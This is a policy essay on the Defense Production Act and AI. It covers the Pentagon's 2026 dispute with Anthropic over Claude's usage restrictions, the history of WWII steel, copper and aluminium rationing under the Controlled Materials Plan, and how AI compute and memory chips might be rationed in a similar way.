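Trump's Pentagon turned to the DPA with a different aim. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. It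 kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought Claude was too unreliable for the first and existing law was inadequate for the second.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or perhaps invoke the DPA, declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* quoted experts who called such a use of the law unprecedented and open to challenge in court.

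Amodei refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth soon announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The government had apparently dropped the DPA threat, as Lawfare noted at the time, and has not fully explained why in public. The label was quicker and punished the company at once, whereas a compulsory order would have left the military depending on a supplier it had just coerced.

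The two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as indispensable and the other treats it as a danger. Judge Rita Lin relied on that contradiction when she ruled for Anthropic in the California court on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the label violated the procurement law Hegseth had cited. The government had pointed to a risk that Anthropic might sabotage or switch off its model, but Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access a model once the military is running it.

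A second case, under a different procurement law, went the other way. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label, citing an active military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. Neither court had to decide whether the DPA threat was lawful, because the government never carried it out.

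### Can Title I make a company supply or change a model?

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on exactly what the government demands. That seems right, though Rozenshtein is not neutral, having later filed a brief for Anthropic in the Washington case.

Suppose the Pentagon ordered the version of Claude it already had, without the two restrictions. Anthropic had sold the model to the military and was plainly capable of supplying it. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so dropping them would not have required any change to the software. The government could also argue that Title I lets a president allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks defence requires. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement about the supply-chain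 label, makes the underlying policy argument that the military faces uncertainty if a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic would reply that Title I determines which customer a firm serves first, but not the terms of sale. Commerce Department regulations support this argument, since they let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale". The government could respond that Anthropic's terms weren't regularly established, because it had already given the military a looser policy than it gave other customers. But the military version had always included the two disputed restrictions. The president could also try to have the regulation rewritten. The government would have had a reasonable chance of winning on this demand, especially before judges who defer to it on military matters.

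The Pentagon would have had a weaker legal case if it had wanted a Claude trained to refuse less. Engineers cannot update a finished model like ordinary software and have to train a new one. The Pentagon would have been ordering a product that did not exist, and the regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply. The government's best precedent is from March 2020, when Trump used Title I of the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors had already begun work on them with a specialist firm and did not go to court, so the example shows little about whether the government could compel an unwilling company.

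A company would also object on First Amendment grounds. Apple did so in 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order requiring it to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that making it write code was compelled speech, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way into the phone. An AI company's argument might be stronger, because a model's training reflects its developer's choices about what it should and should not write. Judge Lin's ruling doesn't settle this, because it concerned punishment for criticising the government.

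Title I excludes employment contracts, so officials could order a company to retrain its model but could not order any particular researcher to do it, a power British ministers had in 1940. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington appeal. If a government forced a frontier AI company to do work its staff thought wrong, so many of them might quit that the company could not do it.

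Very little in this dispute applies to using these powers to restrain AI companies. The directive power might let the government order a company to hold back a model, but officials would have to explain how less production promotes national defence. Their most likely argument would be that holding back a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems serves "critical infrastructure protection". When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, it used export controls instead.

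### The Nvidia report

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resigned over personal conduct on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on the 23rd. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed threatening the board with the DPA to get him back. A Pentagon official replied that the conversations "never happened" (Cook 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The Post's sources and the Pentagon official were all anonymous, but Trump said openly that he had persuaded the board to reinstate Huang.

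The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out that the DPA does not let a president choose a company's executives. But an administration official told the Post that the law could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects, which would cost it money. Nvidia sells all the advanced chips it can get made, so each rated order would delay a customer who might be paying more. Such a threat could work even if no court would approve its purpose, because the board would have to weigh years of litigation against one appointment. Whether or not anyone made the threat, the possibility is an argument for requiring the president to publish every Title I order with its reasons. Publication would not cover private threats. Limiting the power to real emergencies would do more, because officials would then have less to threaten companies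 with.

### The European version

The European Union has similar powers with a clearer trigger. Under its Chips Act of 2023, member governments can declare a semiconductor supply crisis if the European Commission proposes it. As a last resort, the Commission may then send a *priority-rated order* that obliges a chip plant to serve a critical sector first at a fair price, but only if the plant accepted that duty in exchange for special legal status or public support. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which began to apply in May 2026, covers many other goods but is gentler, since a firm may decline the Commission's request and is bound only if it accepts. Neither law clearly covers AI models, and European plants make few of the chips that train them. Still, an American government could usefully copy the Chips Act's bargain by writing a duty to supply compute in a declared emergency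 into the loans and federal land leases that data-centre builders are asking for now. It would then have a signed agreement to enforce instead of a disputed reading of a law from 1950.

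## How steel, copper and aluminium were rationed

In the first half of 1942 the American armed services and other government buyers signed over $100 billion of war contracts, more than the whole economy had ever produced in a year. There was not nearly enough steel, copper or aluminium to fill the orders. The government tried three ways of allocating the metal. It began with priority ratings, which put orders in a queue, and then tried the Production Requirements Plan, which gave each factory its own ration. In 1943 it turned to the Controlled Materials Plan (CMP), which gave each government agency a ration to divide among its contractors.

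### Priority ratings

From the summer of 1940, officials built up a system that rated orders A, B or C, with ten grades in each letter and A-1 at the top. A contractor could pass his rating on to his suppliers for anything he judged necessary for the job. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of the war agencies, describes firms applying for ratings to get wheelbarrows and paint brushes.

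The top grade, A-1, spread quickly. Landon-Lane and Rockoff point out that nobody could blame an official for a late delivery if he had rated the contract A-1, so officials had a strong incentive to rate everything A-1. Contractors did the same with their subcontracts. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten new grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they added AA and AAA above those. People called this *priorities inflation*. The grades stabilized only when raw materials had become plentiful.

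The ratings put no limit on how much metal a customer could take. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of plate a month. If 60 tons of its orders have the top rating, A-1, those customers get their plate and the rest wait. If 200 tons are A-1, the mill can fill only half of those orders, and the rating doesn't show which are more urgent. Officials came to call such a rating a "hunting license". Ratings also had no expiry date, so a firm could use one in any month, while the War Production Board was trying to budget metal by the quarter.

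By June 1942, as many as 130,000 applications for priority ratings were reaching Washington each week. That month, demand for steel was 11.1 million tons and supply was 5.7 million, according to Time's *Last Chance for Purp* (1942). That summer, Wright Aeronautical closed a department of 3,000 men at its New Jersey engine plant for two days because it lacked materials, and many other production lines stopped briefly.

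### The feasibility dispute

No rationing method could have met demand for 11.1 million tons of steel from a supply of 5.7 million. Some officials therefore argued that the military programmes were too large, and that the government had to cut them before any rationing system could work. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the Budget Bureau's history, reports that in January 1942 the board put the services' programmes for the year at about $60 billion, based on an incomplete list, and estimated that the country could produce about $40 billion. The same history puts the excess for 1943 at about $45 billion.

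Simon Kuznets, an economist who had done much to develop the measurement of national income in the 1930s, worked on the problem for the board's Planning Committee and may have been the first to identify it, in a memorandum of March 1942. Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, took the committee's findings to Roosevelt and asked that the services cut their own programmes, which they did slowly. On 6 October Robert Nathan, who chaired the committee, told the board that the 1943 programmes totalled $115 billion and that the country could not produce it all.

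The generals had some reason to defend high targets. Roosevelt's call in January 1942 for 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks in one year had pushed industry to attempt more than most experts thought possible, and production in 1942 beat the board's theoretical maximum by about a tenth. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the army's supply organisation, thought so little of the economists' report that he advised Nathan to keep it away from thoughtful people.

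The economists replied that an impossible target does harm even before it is missed. Factories finish the easy items early and fall behind on the hard ones, which leaves an army with equipment it cannot use. The board's staff found shipyards holding steel they could not use for 18 months, while the navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines. Some supply officers were trying to finish goods in 1942 that would have sat in storage for two years. Using steel and valves for those goods was delaying equipment for the landings in North Africa.

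The economists were right on the main point. The army cut its 1942 programme from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, and received roughly that amount. The February figure exceeds the board's January total for all the services, presumably because it includes programmes the board had left out. US production of munitions, war plants and military construction peaked in 1943 at about $80 billion. A $115 billion programme would have taken close to 60 percent of national output that year, when all federal purchases took 44 percent.

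### The Production Requirements Plan

The War Production Board had been rationing some scarce materials, such as copper, one at a time. The Production Requirements Plan was its first attempt to ration them together, plant by plant. Each manufacturer reported what it made and under which priority ratings, how much of each metal it used and had in stock, what orders it held, and what it would need each month. The board added up the reports, compared the totals with supply, reduced the requests, and told each plant how much it could buy in the next three months.

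In theory, this was better than any earlier system. Officials could coordinate allotments of the metals, so that a plant whose copper they had cut would not receive steel it could no longer use. They could also take account of a firm's stocks, and the reports revealed large excess inventories. The board planned to hold back a reserve for emergencies and mistakes.

The plan began as a voluntary scheme in December 1941, and Nelson made it compulsory in June 1942. Accounts of how many firms it covered range from 10,000 to 30,000. The board had to process millions of statistics every quarter, and *Time* repeated a Washington joke that only six men understood the plan and five of them had gone crazy.

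Firms also had trouble with the forms. A bolt maker, for example, seldom knew whether its bolts would end up in a bomber or a tractor. Contractors asked for more than they needed because they expected a cut, and they could always explain the excess afterwards by saying a contract had fallen through. Critics worried that if the board lost one firm's papers, it might shut down the only maker of a bombsight part.

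By that autumn, Time was reporting that the plan was overwhelmed by its own reports. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite an older study that attributes the failure to an organisation too small for the work, too little time, and opposition inside the board. The army also disliked the plan, partly because it would have replaced the ratings that army and navy officers handed out. The plan was probably unworkable, but it never had a fair trial. The board announced its successor on 2 November, a month into the quarter that was supposed to be its full test.

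### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who came to the board from the Army and Navy Munitions Board in September 1942, developed the new plan. He had several proposals to draw on. A committee of the board's steel experts had just returned from Britain and recommended the British system of steel allocation. A group of car-industry engineers wanted every war contract to come with warrants for the metal it required. The armed services wanted a fixed percentage of each metal, to divide as they pleased. Eberstadt brought supporters of these proposals together with advisers flown in from Britain and worked out a compromise.

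The War Production Board's *General Instructions on Bills of Materials* (1942) set out the definitions. The controlled materials were carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium in certain shapes. An *allotment* was the quantity of one of them that an agency or a firm could receive in a given period. The system ran in a cycle, quarter by quarter:

1. Manufacturers worked out how much metal went into each product, including scrap, and how many months passed between the delivery of the metal and the finished article. They sent these figures up through the main contractors to the government agency buying the product.
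2. Each claimant agency used the figures to turn its programme into tons of metal, and submitted a claim. At first there were seven claimants: the War Department, the Navy, the Maritime Commission, a unit acting for military aircraft, the Lend-Lease office that supplied the Allies, the Board of Economic Warfare, and the Office of Civilian Supply.
3. The War Production Board estimated how much of each metal the mills would produce.
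4. The board's Requirements Committee divided the metal. Every claimant had a seat, but the decision belonged to the chairman, who was Eberstadt at first.
5. Each agency cut its programme to fit its allotment, then divided the allotment among its main contractors. Each share carried a number that identified the programme and the month.
6. The contractors kept what they needed for their own purchases and passed the rest down to subcontractors with the number attached. The number worked as a ration coupon, and a mill honoured it.
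7. The mills reported their shipments to the board, which could then check that no agency had overdrawn its account.

Cheating was a crime, with a penalty of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

Suppose the Navy allotted a shipyard 10,000 tons of steel for destroyers. If the yard bought 7,000 tons directly from the mills, it had 3,000 left for the firms making its boilers and turbines, and giving them more meant using less itself. Under the earlier rating system, the yard could have put its top rating on every order, whatever the quantity.

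Deliveries of the three metals also no longer depended on ratings, a change Gropman calls revolutionary. Once the committee had fitted the programmes to the supply, every approved programme had an equal right to its metal. In practice some programmes still came first, as landing craft did before the invasion of France. Ratings also continued for everything outside the plan, including most parts.

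The CMP needed far fewer central decisions than the Production Requirements Plan. Instead of judging the needs of thousands of plants, the board judged seven claims, or fourteen by the summer of 1943, when the claimants included the rubber, petroleum and housing programmes. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore call the plan a retreat from detailed central planning, which is a fair description of how it divided the work. But military procurement officers and large contractors, rather than a market, took over the detailed decisions and could now set how much steel their suppliers received.

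Some products did not fit this chain. A maker of ball bearings might sell to thousands of firms working for every agency, and collecting a small steel allotment from each would have been impractical. The board called these Class B products and let their makers apply to it directly. The War Production Board's *Official CMP Class B Product List* (1942) includes electric motors, spark plugs, lawn mowers and glue pots. A firm had to file a separate application for each class of product. Everything else containing the controlled metals was Class A and went through the claimant agencies. For Class B products, the board still had to judge manufacturers' needs itself, as it had under the older plan.

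The CMP started in April 1943 alongside the old controls and became compulsory in July. Eberstadt's papers, which deal mostly with staffing, suggest that bringing it in took eight months partly because it was very hard to find people with experience of controlling materials who would move to Washington. The board also had to open schools to teach officials and businessmen the procedure. Nelson had dismissed Eberstadt in February, before the plan started, in a quarrel over who would control production.

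### Sharing out the steel for late 1943

The figures for the last quarter of 1943 show the plan in operation. Steel is in millions of short tons (2,000 pounds each), and the other metals are in millions of pounds.

| Metal | Expected supply | Claimed by agencies | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 15.376 | 19.599 | 16.699 | 15.890 |
| Alloy steel | 2.409 | 2.944 | 2.607 | 2.417 |
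| Copper | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper alloys | 1,819 | 2,175 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminium | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies claimed 19.599 million tons of carbon steel, 27.5 percent more than the board expected the mills to produce. Some of the excess was padding, because an agency that expected a cut had reason to ask for more. Landon-Lane and Rockoff, who collected these figures, put the board's allotment at 16.699 million tons in their table and 16.898 million in their text. On either figure, the agencies got about 85 percent of what they claimed.

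The board also allotted between 9 and 10 percent more steel than it expected to be available. Its report suggests that it wanted to keep the mills under pressure to produce as much as they could. It may also have been allowing for the allotments that always went unused, but that could hardly have been its original motive. The board had overallotted by 11 percent in the previous quarter too, and it was surprised when the agencies did not use everything they had received.

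Officials called this *allotment attrition*. In the third quarter the agencies passed on only 93 percent of their carbon steel. Apparently, contractors also ordered less than their allotments, and mills shipped less than the contractors ordered. The army's official historian, R. Elberton Smith, listed several causes: agencies had overstated their needs, programmes had shrunk after the allotments went out, officials were keeping reserves, and firms had found metal elsewhere.

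Landon-Lane and Rockoff take these unused coupons as important evidence that supply and demand were already close to balance. People do not leave ration coupons unused when the shops are short of meat, and of the causes on Smith's list, only keeping reserves fits a real shortage. Their conclusion is convincing for copper and aluminium, where the agencies passed on less than the mills could supply, but less so for carbon steel, where the agencies still passed on 3 percent more than the expected supply.

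### Parts

However well steel was divided, a ship could not be finished without its valves. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) gave the example of a valve maker with orders for destroyer escorts and for synthetic rubber plants. Even if each programme had planned its deliveries perfectly, their orders could still conflict at his factory. Suppliers had to fill equally rated orders by date of receipt, so the Navy could get electrical equipment for ships a year from launching while the Army waited for something it needed at once.

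The board therefore took control of the order books for the scarcest parts. From February 1943 anyone who wanted to buy one needed the board's approval, and the board could choose which factory filled the order. In June it added a scheme that traced parts through the chain of contracts to the ships or tanks they were for, so that officials could judge which were urgent. The paperwork made the scheme unworkable, and by February 1944 the board had simplified it. The CMP avoided this problem by controlling only a few metals, which every weapon needed and which came from relatively few mills. There were far too many kinds of valve and motor to control the same way.

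### Did the plan cause the production surge?

For decades most historians thought that the CMP had rescued American war production. Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that the plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". Munitions output rose from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943. Smith compared the plan's launch with D-Day, and the economic historian Alan Milward thought there would not have been enough steel for landing craft without it. Rockoff admits that his own 1984 book took the same view.

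Using yearly totals weakens Janeway's argument, because the plan began in the middle of a year. Landon-Lane and Rockoff used the board's monthly index of munitions production and found that output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the CMP became compulsory in July 1943, so it could have risen by only about a sixth after that.

They then ran statistical tests to find the months when the trend changed. Growth in total output sped up in January 1942, straight after Pearl Harbor, from about 0.7 to about 4.4 points a month on the board's index. They found no further break until December 1943, when output began to fall slowly. Ammunition was the only category whose growth sped up between those dates, and it did so in February 1943, before the plan had started even on a trial basis.

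Production figures also suggest that metal shortages had eased. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944. Output then fell because orders fell, and the mills had spare capacity. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) reports that the board had largely solved the problem of materials by 1944 and might even face surpluses, while labour had become the tightest resource.

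Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that firms began to prepare for the Controlled Materials Plan when the War Production Board announced it in November 1942, as a defender of the plan could argue, because few businessmen then trusted the board to stick to a plan. A firm that expected rationing in eight months also had good reason to hoard steel in the meantime. The plan was also slow to take hold. The office that allocated some aluminium parts for aircraft overstated its needs to get a bigger allotment, keeping what one study called a double set of books. Its figures did not match real production until two quarters later, when aircraft output was almost at its peak.

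A better defence is that the CMP kept output growing when it would otherwise have stalled. Output grew easily at first because the country had idle workers and factories. It had far fewer by late 1942, yet output kept growing. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reply that a plant can normally keep up its pace once it has its workers, machines and suppliers. But it can't do so without steel, and production lines had stopped for lack of it in 1942.

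Another test of the Controlled Materials Plan (CMP) allowed for falling unemployment. Munitions output grew about 1.2 percentage points a month faster once the CMP was in force, but the margin of error was several times larger than that, because the test had only a few months of data between the start of the plan and the peak of production. The test therefore cannot rule out a useful effect. The evidence does rule out Janeway's claim that the CMP produced the surge of 1943, because most of that surge came before the plan.

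Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to a gold rush. The government offered good prices for munitions and paid for many of the factories, and firms and workers hurried to take advantage, with plenty of waste and overcrowding. The comparison explains the timing much better than the CMP does. It also suggests that a country can double its weapons output while its rationing system is a mess, if it starts with idle workers and spends freely. But it leaves out the bans on civilian production, which pushed manufacturers towards war work in early 1942 and freed metal for it.

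### What happened to productivity

The CMP might still have helped firms produce more weapons per ton of metal or hour of work, even if it did little for total output, but the evidence for this is thin. Munitions output per ton of steel was rising before the plan and rose a little faster for a while afterwards. In the yards building for the Maritime Commission, which used a great deal of carbon steel, output per hour rose about 12 percent between July 1943 and its peak a few months later. Most of that gain probably came from building the same ship repeatedly. Steel stocks at the yards fell to a low in August 1943, as the plan's designers would have hoped, but then rose again.

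Output per worker across the munitions industry nearly tripled between September 1941 and September 1942, from 27 to 79 on an index where September 1943 is 100. It then grew much more slowly, reaching 113 at the end of 1944. These figures are hard to interpret because the industry had started from almost nothing, with untrained workers and unfinished plants.

Kuznets thought ordinary statistics overstated war production. Many contracts paid a firm's costs plus a fee, so an inefficient factory could appear to produce more. He estimated that in the first half of 1943 war industries were about 75 percent as efficient as comparable peacetime industries had been in 1939. His adjusted totals for war output in 1942 and 1943 were about 40 percent below the board's. They also levelled off sooner, growing only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943, which is further evidence against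 a surge caused by the CMP.

The economic historian Alexander Field is more pessimistic. In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), he argues that productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) fell in American manufacturing as a whole between 1941 and 1948. Firms switched from products they were good at making to ones they had never made. Shortages left people and machines idle, and firms made the shortages worse by hoarding.

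In *Learning by Necessity*, the economist Ethan Ilzetzki studied the records of individual aircraft plants and found that extra orders raised productivity substantially, mainly in plants already short of capacity. Those plants found better production methods, sent more work to outside firms and reduced absenteeism. He used changes in military strategy, which altered the aircraft the government wanted, to separate the effect of new orders from improvements a plant would have made anyway.

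Field and Ilzetzki can both be right. A bomber plant can learn very fast because it starts out doing the work badly, while average productivity across manufacturing falls because so many firms are starting at once. Ilzetzki's findings suggest that heavy demand can force a busy industry to improve, so a government need not assume that output will stop rising as soon as factories look full. Field's findings are a reason to be wary of moving an economy suddenly into unfamiliar work, because productivity suffers. Manufacturers went through some of this again when the war ended and they had to go back to making cars and refrigerators.

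## Whether compute could be rationed the same way

The Controlled Materials Plan (CMP) was manageable because every weapon needed the same few metals and relatively few mills made them. Compute is similar in that a handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, the factories cannot keep up with orders, and a few very large customers take much of the output. But chips may be harder to ration because they last for years, their owners rent them out by the hour, and most of the factories are in Taiwan and South Korea.

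### Where compute comes from

Nvidia designs its chips and pays others to make them. The processors come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS. Each processor needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the memory business. TSMC usually joins the processor and memory into a finished chip, which goes into a data centre. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

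Demand now exceeds what this chain can supply. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that customers wanted about three times as many of its most advanced chips as it could make. TSMC reportedly refused requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps Google produce its own chips. CNAS cites data showing that the rental price of one Nvidia chip, the B200, rose from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to over $5 in mid-March, although computing normally gets cheaper every year. A new factory takes two to four years to build.

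The memory shortage also affects people who never use AI. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips takes three to four times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, which leaves less capacity for phones and laptops. Some memory prices rose more than 600 percent during 2025. Memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and they remain cautious because earlier busts reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers to three. In December 2026 Android Authority reported a forecast by IDC, a market research firm, that the average smartphone would cost about 29 percent more this year. IDC expects phone makers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

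Phones use memory, so officials who rationed it would also be deciding how many people could afford a phone. In 1943 the Office of Civilian Supply had a seat on the committee that allocated steel, and phone buyers would need a similar advocate.

Companies already ration compute. TSMC reserves capacity for steady customers such as Apple, even when they pay less. Anthropic tightened subscribers' usage limits at peak hours in March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said his company's most intense internal conversations were about who gets compute. A government plan would take over some of these decisions, so it would be a smaller step than it sounds. But officials would know far less about the companies' customers than the companies do.

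### What to ration

New chips are the easiest thing to count. Epoch AI converts each type into *H100-equivalents* by comparing its peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents sold by the main designers in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were already running worldwide by then, and a ration of new chips would leave those with their present users. The army needed more steel to build more tanks, but a company with a million chips can keep using them for years.

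That matters less because the total grows so fast. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or 11 percent of the running total. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a board had frozen OpenAI's compute that December and the world total had still grown at that rate, OpenAI's share would have fallen to about 4 percent a year later. A freeze on new chips would barely hurt a company in the first month but would leave it far behind within a year.

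HBM is the closest match to the wartime metals, since nearly every leading AI chip contains it. CNAS suggests letting memory makers export it only to approved chip designers, which would be practical because so few firms need raw HBM. But Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean, so an American board could give direct orders only to Micron.

A ration of chip-hours would cover old chips as well as new ones, and cloud companies already meter hours for billing. But some chips do much more in an hour than others. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, and memory and the links between chips also affect how much a user gets done. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year when plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A ration in H100-hours would have missed much of that growth, whereas a ton of steel plate was about equally useful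 to a shipyard from one quarter to the next.

Electricity use is the hardest thing to hide, because utilities meter it. But it is an even looser measure of computing, since each generation of chips does more with the same power. OpenAI's electrical capacity rose a little under tenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its computing capacity rose about 17-fold, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

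In an ordinary shortage, rationing new chips would be enough for most purposes. A war over Taiwan would nearly stop the supply of new chips, leaving little to ration except hours on existing ones. Such a war is also the most likely reason for a full plan, so officials preparing one should learn how to ration hours.

### Who would claim, and who would fill the orders

The claimants of 1943 were mostly government agencies buying weapons. The federal government buys only a small share of the country's compute, and most of the rest serves private customers or trains private models. If federal departments claimed compute, the Pentagon would ask for the military's share, the Energy Department for scientists' share, and some office in the Commerce Department for nearly everyone else's.

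That office would make the hardest decisions, because it would have to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, and between both of them and a hospital chain. Wartime officials could rank claims using the list of ships and aircraft the military had requested, but nobody has written such a list for AI.

The large companies could instead claim directly from the board. The wartime Production Requirements Plan, which rationed metal factory by factory, broke down under the paperwork of many thousands of firms. Compute has far fewer big users. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents used in December 2025, or 38 percent of the world's running total. A board could study five claims in detail. But direct claims would also give these companies regular access to the officials who decide,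 while their smaller rivals applied to a common pool.

Chip designers would do the job the steel mills did. Nvidia made about two-thirds of the H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2025, and Washington could order it to refuse any customer without an allotment number. Title I of the Defense Production Act might well allow this if the president first found the chips scarce. Google and Amazon would be harder to control because they design chips largely for their own data centres, so somebody would have to audit them. TSMC would take such orders only if Taiwan agreed, although Washington has some leverage because TSMC's factories depend on American equipment and software.

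A university laboratory or a start-up would not fit into this arrangement, since it rents compute a few hours at a time instead of buying chips. The CMP had the same trouble with ball bearings and let their makers apply directly to the board. Cloud companies could likewise apply for blocks of hours to rent to small customers and report how many they had rented out.

### One quarter, worked through

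The table's supply figure, about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, is an estimate of sales in the last quarter of 2025, excluding the 132,000 sold by the Chinese company Huawei. The estimate is rough, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its figures a margin of about 1.5 times in either direction. It is also a year old. Epoch AI reports that quarterly sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so the figure for the end of 2026 is probably nearer 11 million. The claimants' figures are all invented. The table includes allied countries as claimants because American firms sell chips abroad. The Lend-Lease office similarly claimed steel for the Allies in 1943.

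| Claimant (thousands of H100-equivalents) | Real need | Claim | Allotment | Allotment if everyone had claimed only what they needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence | 300 | 450 | 233 | 220 |
| Public research and health | 200 | 300 | 155 | 147 |
| Safety testing of AI models | 100 | 100 | 52 | 73 |
| Allied countries | 1,300 | 1,700 | 880 | 953 |
| Frontier AI companies | 2,600 | 3,900 | 2,019 | 1,907 |
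| Other businesses | 1,500 | 2,050 | 1,061 | 1,100 |
| Total | 6,000 | 8,500 | 4,400 | 4,400 |

The board in this example cuts every claim to 52 percent. The safety testers claimed exactly what they needed and get 29 percent less than they would have if everyone had been honest. The frontier companies claimed 50 percent more than they needed and gain 112,000. Next quarter the safety testers will pad their claim too. A sensible committee wouldn't cut every claim by the same percentage, but to do better it would first have to work out who was padding.

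During the shortages after the pandemic, chip customers double-booked orders to make sure they got something, and manufacturers who expanded to meet those orders lost money. Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether the AI demand is real. A board that saw all the claims at once could catch some duplicates. For example, Amazon and Anthropic might both claim chips that Amazon meant to rent to Anthropic. Officials would need to know who owns and who uses each data centre, and Epoch AI's list of the largest ones shows that these are often different companies. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, for instance, and Anthropic uses it.

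Some allotments would go unused. At the end of 1943 the War Production Board allotted about 9 percent more carbon steel than it expected the mills to make, and the agencies passed on about 95 percent of their allotments. At the same proportions, buyers would hold rights to about 4.55 million H100-equivalents when only 4.4 million were available. Buyers whose orders couldn't be filled could go to the front of the queue the next quarter.

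Unused hours are a bigger problem, because idle chip time can't be saved for later. If the board let holders sell their spare hours, they could profit by claiming more than they needed. If it cut the next allotment of anyone who left hours unused, engineers would run pointless jobs in the last week of the quarter to use up their hours. The least bad rule is probably to let users return hours early without penalty and have the cloud companies rent them out at the normal price.

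The system also depends on a shortage, which for copper and aluminium had apparently ended by late 1943. Wei has said that chip supply will meet demand in 2027, while the chief executive of SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030. Once supply catches up, allotments no longer limit what buyers can get. A government that wanted to restrain AI at that point would have to set the total below what the factories produced and leave working chips idle. The wartime boards did not do this with steel, and the companies that had paid for the chips would fight it.

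### Following the chips

Suppose the Pentagon allots 100,000 of its H100-equivalents to a contractor building a data centre. The contractor writes the allotment number on its order, and Nvidia ships the chips and reports the shipment to the board. Nvidia will have reserved the factory time long before, because customers have already booked all of TSMC's capacity for its newest type of chip through 2028. At first, therefore, the board could use allotments only to decide who received finished chips.

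Over some months, they would also change what the factories made. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to a newer chip that American firms had ordered.

Checking how chips are used after delivery is harder. In 1943 an inspector could see whether a shipyard had built the destroyer, but a chip training a new model looks from the outside much like one answering customers' questions. Cloud companies keep billing records, but only Google knows how it divides its own chips between research and search. Inspectors would need to access and understand the software that schedules the work.

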